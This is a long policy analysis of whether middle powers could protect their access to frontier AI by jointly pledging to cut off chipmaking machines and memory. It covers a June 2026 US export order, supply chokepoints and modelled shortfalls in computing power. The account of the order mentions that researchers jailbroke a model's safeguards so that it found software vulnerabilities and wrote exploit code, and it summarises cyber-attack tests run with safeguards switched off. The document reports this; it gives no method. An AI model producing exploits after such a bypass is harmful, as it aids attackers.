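# Could middle powers secure access to frontier AI by pledging joint supply cutoffs?

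## What would a joint supply pledge promise, and to whom?

A joint supply pledge is a proposed agreement among countries that make scarce inputs for artificial intelligence, such as chipmaking machines and memory. The members would announce in advance that if a foreign government cut off their access to the most capable AI models, they would together stop exporting those inputs to that country's AI industry. The pledge is meant to deter governments from ordering such a cutoff. Two events in 2026 drew interest to the idea. In a speech at Davos, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged the world's middle powers to band together (Bertoldi and Buti, 2026, *The promise of a middle-power alliance*). In June, the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to bar foreigners from its best models, though it later lifted the order.

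Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. The few companies that develop and sell them are called providers. A provider state is the government with legal power over a provider, in practice the United States or China. A middle power is a country with weight in the world economy or the AI supply chain but no leading frontier developer under its control. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test and finds two borderline cases. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both below 10^26 training operations, the threshold for a frontier model under Californian law.

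Frontier AI models can be switched off from abroad because customers don't have their own copies. A model is a very large file of numbers that takes racks of specialised chips to run, and providers keep the files of their best models secret. A customer in Seoul or Munich sends a request over the internet to a data centre, where the model runs and sends back an answer. If the provider stopped replying, the customer would have nothing that still worked. Five US companies also control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Building AI at home doesn't necessarily end the dependence on the US. Japan's Noetra project, which develops models for robots and factories, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to US jurisdiction, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026)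 points out.

A country that loses access can fall back on open models. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish models for download, and nobody can recall a copy that a user already has. The harm from an access cut therefore depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) call this gap the "frontier premium". If the premium is small, an access cut is a nuisance and hardly worth a trade war. If it is large and progress is fast, Washington has both the motive and the means to ration its best systems, and the Carnegie researchers find supply-chain leverage most valuable in this case.

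### The parts of the pledge

Middle powers might jointly pledge to stop exporting chipmaking machines and memory to American customers within thirty days if the United States orders its providers to deny users in the pledging countries a frontier model that American firms can buy. They would all resume exports when Washington lifts the order. They would have to negotiate each of these terms.

The pledge needs the countries that control the inputs to frontier AI, because a country with nothing to withhold adds little beyond moral support. Those countries are few, and most of them depend on the United States for their defence.

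In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested a usable standard for the access members would demand: parity with the American commercial market. Any model on sale in the United States would also be on sale in the partner country. Members could then detect less obvious reneging, such as slower service or a six-month delay, by comparing what they get with what American customers get. Leicht thinks parity would be much harder to secure for governments, or for restricted programmes like Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected institutions the company's Mythos model. Demanding that access too would mean asking the United States to share something close to a weapon, and Washington would first want shared security standards, including rules about ties to China.

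Defining the trigger is harder still. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (2026), Guy Ward-Jackson of the Tony Blair Institute and Keegan McBride of Oxford discuss a different plan, a reserve capacity that would let Europe build its own model in a crisis. They warn of paralysis if governments have not agreed beforehand what counts as a crisis, and they want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, under which allies treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Their candidate triggers include sudden export restrictions and "regulatory divergence". Export restrictions are easier to identify because they come as dated orders, whereas lawyers could argue for a year over whether regulatory divergence had occurred.

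The June case shows how much the wording of the trigger matters. The order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everybody, including Americans. Leicht said while the models were down that this was "perfectly compliant with access parity in some way", because no market had access. A trigger tied to outcomes would therefore not have been met during the event that made people want a pledge, whereas one tied to the government's order would have been. The order is the better trigger because it is the act the coalition wants to prevent, but it would miss pressure applied without a formal order. In the same weeks, according to Winter-Levy, the administration appeared to strong-arm OpenAI into limiting access to its newest model.

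The inputs usually proposed for a cutoff are extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print chip patterns and are made only by the Dutch company ASML, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, which comes mainly from South Korea. Private companies own these goods. A government can refuse an export licence, but it would be ordering its national champion to turn away some of its best customers, and Ward-Jackson observes in *The Limits of Leverage* that Western governments have no established method for doing this.

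Proposals tend to neglect how a supply cutoff would end. A threat works only if the target gains by backing down, and Washington gains nothing by restoring access if members then continue the cutoff over tariffs. The voting rule also matters. If the cutoff lapses unless every member renews it, Washington can wait for the renewal date and needs to win over only one member. If it continues until every member agrees to stop, any one government can prolong it.

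### A broken contract or a government order

A promise of access can fail because the company breaks it or because the company's government forbids it, and these two failures call for quite different responses.

Companies break commitments for business reasons. According to Leicht, OpenAI partly backed out of its share of a data centre project in Britain, citing copyright rules and energy prices. A customer in that position can sue or buy from a competitor, and threatening the American chip supply over such a dispute would be grossly disproportionate.

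When a government orders a provider to cut off access, the provider's competitors may have to obey too. The provider also loses foreign sales, which makes it a possible ally. Leicht would build a strategy on this, in which countries offer providers data centres in exchange for a written guarantee of parity. The companies would then lobby Washington for an exemption because they do not want to default on their contracts. Chatham House, the London policy institute, likewise recommends that countries offer frontier companies specialised capabilities in exchange for guaranteed long-term access. Leicht prefers contracts with companies to deals with the US government because government deals tend to spread into other subjects. He recalls that the American side brought food safety standards into talks over a British-American technology agreement.

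A friendly company can lobby on behalf of its foreign customers, but it cannot overrule an export order. Its foreign business may even help provoke one. Leicht's interviewer, Tom Reed, cited a *Wired* report that Anthropic had provoked the June order in part by giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean firm that the administration alleged had ties to China. Leicht conceded that commercial contracts protect mainly against economic discrimination, and much less against a government that believes its security is at stake.

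So the threat has to move the government, and a supply cutoff does this indirectly. It first hurts chipmakers and data centre builders, then the providers, who would lose hardware after already losing foreign customers. The providers might lobby the government harder to restore access, or they might turn against the coalition. Their reaction is hard to predict and probably depends on whether they blame the government for starting the dispute.

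### When a threat deters

Strategists call this kind of threat deterrence by punishment. The coalition cannot physically stop an access cut. It can only promise to make the other side regret one. (Deterrence by denial would mean making the cut pointless, for instance by having an equally good model at home.)

Three quantities decide whether the punishment is enough. Let G be what the target gains by cutting access, H the harm that the supply cutoff would do to it, and q the chance, as the target sees it, that the coalition will carry out the threat. If the target leaves access alone, nothing changes. If it cuts access, it collects G for certain and suffers H with probability q, so its expected result is G − qH. The cut is a bad bet when that number is negative. The target is therefore deterred when

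q × H > G.

Suppose, for illustration, that cutting middle powers' access to frontier AI is worth 10 units to Washington, and that a complete supply cutoff would do it 50 units of harm. The threat works if Washington puts the chance of a cutoff above 20%. If American firms hold large stocks of memory and spare parts, so that the harm is only 15, the chance must be above about 67%. If the harm is below 10, the threat fails even when Washington is certain the cutoff would follow, because cutting access is worth more to it than the harm it would suffer.

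Pooling inputs is attractive because it raises H, but it can also lower q. Suppose a plan works only if all five members act, and each would do so with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. The chance that all five act is then 33%. Real governments watch each other, so their decisions would not be independent, and a partial cutoff would still hurt. But if a plan needs every member, the chance that they all act is no higher than the chance that the least willing one does.

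Carrying out the threat would also hurt the coalition, and the threat is less believable because the target knows this. Ward-Jackson compares a chokepoint (an input with few suppliers, no quick substitute and high barriers to entry) to a bee sting, because using it means losing it as the victim starts building a replacement. Sandbu (2026), in the *Financial Times* column *It is time for Europe to weaponise its chokepoints*, distinguishes having instruments of coercion from being willing to use them, and judged that Europe's leaders were not yet willing. In the terms used here, Europe has some H and very little q.

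The condition also assumes that someone in the target government makes this calculation. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that the June order was domestic cybersecurity policy and that the officials who wrote it did not seriously consider its effect on allies. A public pledge could help, since a threat signed by ten governments is difficult to overlook. But Leicht also doubts that rational economic incentives truly bind an administration that acts on personal loyalties and immediate effects. If he is right, a larger H would not reliably help.

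### Who has proposed it

Judith Dada, who co-wrote *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's decline, with Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, sketched a coalition in *The Economist* after the June cut. As Ward-Jackson reports it in *The Future's Not Set*, the Dutch would bring ASML, South Korea high-bandwidth memory, Japan other chipmaking tools, Canada and Norway energy, Germany its factory data, and Britain talent and security experience. These are all good bargaining chips, but fewer of them would work in a supply cutoff. Governments can stop shipments of chipmaking machines and memory at the border. American companies might like more German factory data and British talent, which makes these useful in a trade, but withholding them would put almost no pressure on the companies.

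Ward-Jackson argues that middle powers should pool the sources of leverage on this list. He was replying to Leicht, who estimated that a frontier model built by middle powers would cost roughly $500 billion over four years and concluded that it would take a political will nobody has shown. Ward-Jackson would try leverage first, since a coalition that held would save the $500 billion. He admits that ASML alone has given the Dutch almost no real-world leverage, because the United States can retaliate through security, finance and trade, but he thinks a group would have more leverage than any one country. He sees little harm in a failed attempt, which would serve as a trial run for the bigger project that would have failed for the same reason. That may understate the harm, because a coalition that falls apart in public shows Washington which members give way and what it takes to make them, so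 the next threat starts with a lower q. His proposal is also a negotiating position rather than a pledge in the strict sense, since it has no trigger and no advance commitment to stop exports.

Tom Davidson's plan, published by the research organisation Forethought before the June cut, is more confrontational. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and fears that this would leave everyone else powerless. He proposes a "chips for frontier access" deal, in which middle powers keep supplying the United States with advanced chips and the United States keeps giving them its best AI. Middle powers would back this with a threat to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. That would do more harm than withholding them, because the United States would lose the goods to its rival and the sellers would still have a buyer. It would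 also go beyond a dispute among allies, since the sellers would be siding with China. Davidson concedes that the idea is "pretty far outside the Overton window", the range of what politicians can respectably propose.

He raises a further problem that the other two do not address. Once the United States has superintelligence, it may no longer need other countries' chips, in which case H would fall towards zero and the United States would have no reason to keep the deal. His solution, which he credits to the AI Futures Project, is for allies to demand kill switches on American data centres, so that they could destroy the centres if Washington withdrew access. This is logical, but it is very hard to picture an American president agreeing to it.

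The main doubt about every version is that Washington would split the coalition before it acted, by offering one member a private deal.

No government appears to have adopted such a pledge by December 2026. In April Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced work with France, Germany, Canada and others on AI security, but added, Reuters reported, that nobody should read this as weakening the relationship with the United States. In September Brookings found that middle powers had built no framework of their own to complement the American one, and advised them not to use their supply positions to apply pressure, since that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. In October Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) was still urging Britain to help start cooperation.

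A pledge would need Japan, South Korea and the European Union, which all belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative of 24 signatories to secure AI supply chains. According to Brookings, the State Department drafted a letter telling governments that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters reported the draft in August, but Washington may never have sent it. China is the most likely target, but the draft does not mention it, and the wording is broad enough to cover a supply pledge.

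## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access in June 2026?

June 2026 was the first time the United States cut foreigners off from a frontier model, so it is the best available evidence on how such a cutoff starts and ends. No supply pledge existed at the time, so the episode can't show whether one would have worked.

### From launch to order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable, the public version, has safeguards that block most requests for help with hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, for finding weaknesses in software before attackers do.

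Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered it to obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Because the company could not check its users' nationality, it shut both models down worldwide that evening. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

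Lutnick did not explain what the danger was. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of phrasing requests that got past Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak exposed very little. It tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit code.

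The legal basis for the order was new and rather shaky. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) describes the two provisions involved. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never used that rule to require licences for every foreigner. It had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving a copy, is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees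 in Canada, sued to overturn the order. A court might therefore end a future access cut before any coalition had to act, unless Congress first gives the department clear authority.

### From partial release to full return

The first exemptions went to US organisations. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable remained unavailable. The list had about 100 names, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, and Anthropic described them as US organisations.

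On the same day OpenAI said that it would limit its three new GPT-5.6 models to selected partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested the limit but had not imposed a licence requirement. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' early access to some new models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The company released the models more widely in July. A trigger tied to an order would not cover a delay like this because there was no order, and a demand for parity would not cover it because most American customers waited too.

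Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. Sobhan reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

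Foreign members of Project Glasswing waited longer than the eighteen days usually quoted, which apply to the public model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the restricted model, Mythos 5, only in September. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency could not use. Europe's wait for the restricted model was therefore closer to three months.

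### What the allies did

Keir Starmer's government spent the first weekend lobbying the White House to exempt Britain. A source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Another official told the *New York Post* that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical" (*Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models*, 2026, reposted by Awesome Capital). At the G7 summit in France that week, Carney compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the risk of depending on a single provider.

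European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 14 June that measures like the US order "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that the order showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, raised the matter with the Trump administration, and the EU discussed it again in Washington in the week of 22 June, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*.

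The Commission had earlier taken a firmer tone with Anthropic. Regnier had said that once the Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access" (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). But Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic said it needed clearance from Washington before giving foreign governments access, and that Washington had already blocked some of its attempts to widen the programme. The EU had power over Anthropic, but the decision to grant access rested with the US government.

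Many politicians concluded that Europe should build its own AI. Nolan (2026) collected their reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. Much of the discussion turned to Mistral. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, came closest to proposing a coalition. He wanted the EU to pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. His plan was to build AI together and included no threat to withhold anything.

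No government appears to have officially threatened a supply cutoff. Neither Britain's request nor the Commission's statements included such a threat, and English-language reporting on ASML mentions none from the Dutch government. That reporting covers Tokyo, Seoul and Taipei much less, so one of them could have given a private warning. The Dutch government tended to lobby in this period. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* points out that when Congress was considering the MATCH Act, a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment for China, the Dutch government sent a trade delegation to argue against it but applied no pressure of its own.

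Some allies moved closer to Washington while Fable was still off. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in the last full week of June, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). That seems inconsistent with any plan to use AI supply chains against the United States. But allied governments had reason to expect a short interruption. Insiders were predicting within days that Trump would drop the order for everyone, and few governments would start a trade war over a restriction they expected to end by July.

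### Why the order ended

Lutnick said he lifted the controls because Anthropic had dealt with the risk. The timing fits, since he lifted them soon after Anthropic trained a new classifier (a small AI system that screens requests) that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. But if Anthropic's tests are right, users could get what the classifier blocks from eight other models, so it is hard to believe that the classifier alone made an unacceptable risk acceptable.

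Anthropic's promises were probably worth more to Washington. The company offered government testers wider early access to future models, early warning of serious jailbreaks, and a share of its computing power for government research. Some of this built on work it was already doing, but the government still ended the dispute with more influence over model releases than it had on 9 June.

The order was also hurting Americans. Nextgov reported that the National Security Agency lost access to the latest Mythos, which it had been using. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, from firms including Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter against the order. In *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, written while the models were still unavailable, Shamir (2026) argued that Anthropic could hardly develop models if its foreign researchers were not allowed to access them.

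Anthropic's lobbying probably helped. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Trump at the G7 summit, and Trump later said he no longer saw the company as a national security threat, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The effect of lost sales is harder to judge. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation above $900 billion, so it had a strong reason to settle quickly. But neither of its public statements includes a figure for lost revenue, and its customers could switch to its older models.

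*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy in Focus, offers the simpler explanation that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were on sale elsewhere. This has some merit, but it doesn't explain the timing. Anthropic made the same point publicly on the first evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the order lasted another eighteen days.

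Allied pressure looks like the weakest explanation. Washington refused Britain outright, and the relief that came in the same week as the EU talks went to American organisations. The best argument for allied influence is that, in the final step, Lutnick restored Fable to the whole world when he might have restored it only to Americans. But Anthropic still had no ready way to tell Americans from foreigners, so an American-only release would have kept the model offline for longer.

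Washington therefore most likely lifted the order because it had won concessions from Anthropic and because the order was causing harm at home. One case can't settle this, because all of the pressures acted at once, over less than three weeks, and no ally made a threat. Even a pledge might not have made the case more informative. If members had promised to cut off supplies within thirty days of the order, their deadline would have fallen on 12 July, twelve days after Washington backed down, and they would have claimed credit for a reversal they hadn't caused.

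The order was also a poor test because Washington seems to have gained little from excluding foreigners specifically. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* against reading it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Shamir finds it plausible that officials wanted to stop Fable for everyone, including Americans, and used export controls to do it. In the deterrence condition, G was small, and a target gives up a small G easily. A government that held back AI to give its own companies or army an advantage would have much more to lose by restoring access.

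### What users lost

Most users lost little. Fable had been on sale for only three days when the order cut off access, so claims that hospitals and banks had built it into their work are probably somewhat exaggerated. The order also affected only one provider, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Shamir considers comparable to Fable, stayed on sale throughout. He judged the short-term economic cost to Europe modest. Cyberdefence was the exception. European members of Project Glasswing lost access without notice to Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) adds that users in allied countries had no contractual remedy.

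A cut covering every American provider would leave foreigners with open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) compared benchmark scores and put the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed model on public sale in early December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Open-weight models lagged further in cybersecurity, by six to seven months in October (Epoch AI, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

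A few months can make a large difference in what a model can do. In July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes jointly examined Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results. In 41 tests built on real flaws in browser software, the strongest closed models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in about 20, while Kimi K3 did so in none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so these figures better describe what a Mythos user would lose than what a Fable user would lose.

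By a rough estimate from these numbers, an ordinary business in an eighteen-day cut like June's would work for less than three weeks with a model that is at worst a few months out of date. In a lasting cut by all American providers, it would stay about three months behind for as long as the gap holds, which is a manageable handicap. A national cybersecurity agency would stay half a year behind, possibly while its attackers use newer models. The estimate also assumes that Chinese companies keep publishing their best models and that users can run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Even compressed to half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, so a country falling back on such a model would still need a large supply of AI chips.

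## What could the coalition withhold, and how soon would it hurt?

Anthropic's customers lost Fable within hours of Lutnick's letter. No supply cutoff could hurt the United States that quickly, because the goods middle powers control are used to make AI chips, not to run them. The harm could take a few months or more than a year to appear, depending on what the coalition withholds.

### The chokepoints

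An AI chip starts as a silicon wafer. A coating tool spreads photoresist, a liquid that reacts to light, over the wafer. A lithography machine projects part of the circuit onto the resist, a developer washes the unwanted resist away, and other machines etch the pattern into the silicon. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers, then cuts the wafer into processors. A packaging plant mounts each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the finished part goes into a server.

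The finest layers of a chip need EUV light. Inside an EUV machine, a laser from the German firm Trumpf vaporises droplets of tin, which give off the light. Mirrors from Zeiss, also German, direct it onto the wafer. ASML is the only company that makes these machines, and it recorded sales of 48 in 2025, according to *Financial performance*, a part of its annual report. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity for the standard model at about 65 machines and planned 30% more for 2027.

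A replacement for ASML's advanced chipmaking machines is years away. *Technological Chokepoints* by Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026) notes that Nikon and Canon stopped trying to build them, and that a newcomer would have to rebuild engineering knowledge ASML and its suppliers gathered over decades. China had a prototype by December 2025, but ORF Middle East describes it as not yet commercially viable. Of the challengers DIGITIMES covered in August, Inversion Semiconductor is developing a rival machine around a particle accelerator, while xLight is building only a light source and hopes for a deal with ASML. A factory can also make advanced chips on older machines by repeating the steps many more times, but *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* by van der Lugt (2024) considers mass production impossible that way.

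Germany's part in this is a veto and not a separate weapon. Zeiss sells its EUV mirrors to ASML under an exclusive arrangement, so it has no American chipmaker to refuse. But if Zeiss stopped deliveries for long, ASML would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business", according to ASML's *Strategic report*. The Dutch therefore can't keep a EUV promise, or break one, without Berlin's consent. (Some parts come from ASML's own factories in the United States, which gives Washington a hold on the machines too.)

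Japan has more than 70% of the world photoresist market and 95% of the market for high-end EUV resists, according to TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025). Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era* puts the combined EUV share of three firms, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical, at about 90%. Chipmakers tune their processes to a particular resist, so they need many months to test even a good substitute. Japan's Tokyo Electron also had the entire market for the tools that coat and develop EUV resist when SemiAnalysis examined it some years ago. Its main challenger is the American company Lam Research, which has developed a dry resist that doesn't need those tools.

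Japan has more direct control over JSR than the Netherlands has over ASML, because a fund backed by the Japanese government bought JSR in 2024 and the state could simply instruct it. But Japan's control over resist is weaker in another way, because the resist makers are moving production closer to their customers, and Japanese customs officers can't stop resist that never passes through Japan. According to Tom's Hardware's *JSR builds first Taiwan photoresist plant*, JSR's factory in Taiwan could open as early as 2028, its two main rivals already produce there, and JSR is starting up a plant in South Korea for a newer type of resist.

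South Korea's chokepoint is HBM, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (figures are rounded). Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix, but this matters little for a pledge because Seoul has authority over both.

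Micron is the obvious replacement. It has a larger share of ordinary memory (24%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*) than of HBM, so it could convert some production lines, but slowly. Even SK hynix, with years of experience, ran into signal problems with its newest generation, HBM4, which delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Micron would probably need more than a year to fill much of the gap.

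The most powerful chokepoint is in Taiwan. TSMC manufactures the processors that Nvidia and most of its competitors design, and by common estimates it makes about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced logic chips. Samsung and Intel are the only alternatives outside China. Reworking a design for either company's process takes a year or more, and neither has nearly enough spare capacity. TSMC's factory in Arizona would stay open, but it can't replace the Taiwanese ones. If Taiwan stopped exporting AI processors, American data centres would stop growing almost as soon as the chips already in transit ran out. But Taiwan depends on the United States for protection against China more than any other candidate for the coalition does, so a realistic plan has to work without Taiwan.

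### Where the goods go

Most of these goods don't go to the United States, a fact that proposals for a pledge tend to omit. Only 12% of the machines of all types that ASML sold in 2025 went there, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. South Korea took 25% and Taiwan 22%. Photoresist mostly goes to the same places. A Dutch and Japanese ban on exports to the United States would hurt Intel's and Micron's factories there, and those that TSMC and Samsung are building, but TSMC would still make Nvidia's chips in Taiwan.

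To affect the American AI industry, ASML would have to refuse to sell machines to TSMC. The Netherlands would then be punishing Taiwan for an American decision. It would also hurt South Korea if the ban covered Samsung and SK hynix, which use EUV machines to make the memory that the coalition wants to control. The Dutch could instead sell to TSMC on condition that it make no chips for American AI companies, but this would force Taiwan to take sides. Someone would also have to check which customer each wafer was for.

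A cutoff of HBM would be easier to target at American companies, because the memory makers deal with a small number of large buyers and know what each one ordered. SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers, according to *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business* (Hsiao, 2026). Very little HBM goes straight to the United States either, since packaging plants in Asia join it to the processors first, and Malaysia alone took 22% of South Korea's HBM exports in September. Seoul could instead forbid sales to named American companies, wherever the goods were going. Nvidia would still try to buy through intermediaries, but those purchases would be hard to hide because it needs HBM in very large quantities and to its own specifications.

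### Machines, servicing and materials

Withholding new EUV machines would be the slowest kind of cutoff to take effect. Chip factories would keep producing at their current rate with the machines they already have. They would lose only their planned expansion, and they wouldn't feel that loss for months, because a new machine takes months to install and adjust, and its first chips take months more to make.

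Withholding servicing would affect the machines already in place, which run around the clock and rely on ASML's engineers and on spare parts that often have a single supplier. Services and upgrades brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales, and €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Without servicing, a factory's output would fall as parts wore out, though how fast is uncertain. ASML lists as a business risk that customers may do more of this work themselves or find other firms to do it, though that is surely harder with EUV machines than with older ones. This cutoff would also be hard to aim, since most of the machines that matter are in Taiwan and South Korea.

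Withholding materials and components would hurt soonest because factories use them up. A chip plant cut off from photoresist stops when its stock runs out. A packaging plant without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can't finish AI processors, however many processor dies TSMC delivers.

Existing data centres would keep running under any of these cutoffs. Their chips are already installed, so they need electricity and cooling, not lithography or fresh resist. A few chips fail each year and operators would struggle to replace them, but the loss would be gradual. Apart from those failures, the United States would keep the AI computing power it had on the day of the cutoff, which is enough to run every model it already offers, but that computing power would stop growing.

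### How much growth

Suppose that American AI computing power doubles every year, and call today's amount 1. After *t* years it is 2^*t*.

If HBM deliveries stop today and stocks last three months, US computing power will grow for those three months and then level off at about 1.19 (2^0.25) times today's level. Without the cutoff it would have doubled in a year, so at the end of that year the United States will have 41% less than it otherwise would.

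If the coalition withholds only new EUV machines, chip factories can still finish the expansion for which they already have machines. Suppose this takes a year, during which US computing power still rises from 1 to 2. After that, the factories can add only 1 each year, the same amount as in the first year. Two years after the cutoff, the United States has 3 instead of 4, or 25% less.

The table adds some variations.

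| What stops | Growth without a cutoff | Time since the cutoff | Without the cutoff | With it | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | doubles yearly | 6 months | 1.41 | 1.19 | 16% |
| HBM | doubles yearly | 1 year | 2 | 1.19 | 41% |
| HBM, except Micron's 18% | doubles yearly | 1 year | 2 | 1.34 | 33% |
| HBM | doubles every 5 months | 1 year | 5.28 | 1.52 | 71% |
| New EUV machines | doubles yearly | 1 year | 2 | 2 | none |
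| New EUV machines | doubles yearly | 2 years | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| New EUV machines | doubles yearly | 3 years | 8 | 4 | 50% |

The Micron row is more realistic than the one above it, since no coalition can stop an American company from supplying American customers. The row assumes that Micron covers 18% of the growth that would otherwise have been lost. Micron would cover more if it sent American AI companies the HBM it now sells to others.

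Yearly doubling is probably too low an estimate. Sim and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models doubles about every five months. Part of that growth comes from developers giving a larger share of their chips to single training runs, so the total stock of chips grows more slowly and the 71% is an upper limit. ASML plans to make only 30% more EUV machines in 2027, but computing power can grow faster than that because new machines add to those already working and each generation of processors does more with the same area of silicon.

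Three months of stock is a fair guess for materials. Major chipmakers hold enough of their key materials for several weeks to a few months, according to TrendForce, and American supplies might keep production going for about six months if photoresist ran short. Asian manufacturers have been adding to their stocks since late 2025, DIGITIMES reports. Stocks of HBM are probably smaller, because demand already exceeds supply, but there are also finished processors in warehouses and servers waiting to be installed. If all these stocks lasted six months, the shortfall after a year would be 29% instead of 41%. A public pledge would encourage American companies to build larger stocks, and the thirty days' notice in the example pledge would give them a last chance to do so.

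The EUV estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. It assumes that factories can't get more AI chips out of their existing machines, but they can. ASML's current standard model prints 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for its predecessor, and ASML sells upgrades for machines already in use. Chipmakers could also switch some capacity from phone processors to AI chips. A ban on servicing would block the upgrades, which is a good reason to combine it with a ban on new machines.

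### Two real cutoffs

Single states have tried this kind of pressure twice in recent years, with very different results.

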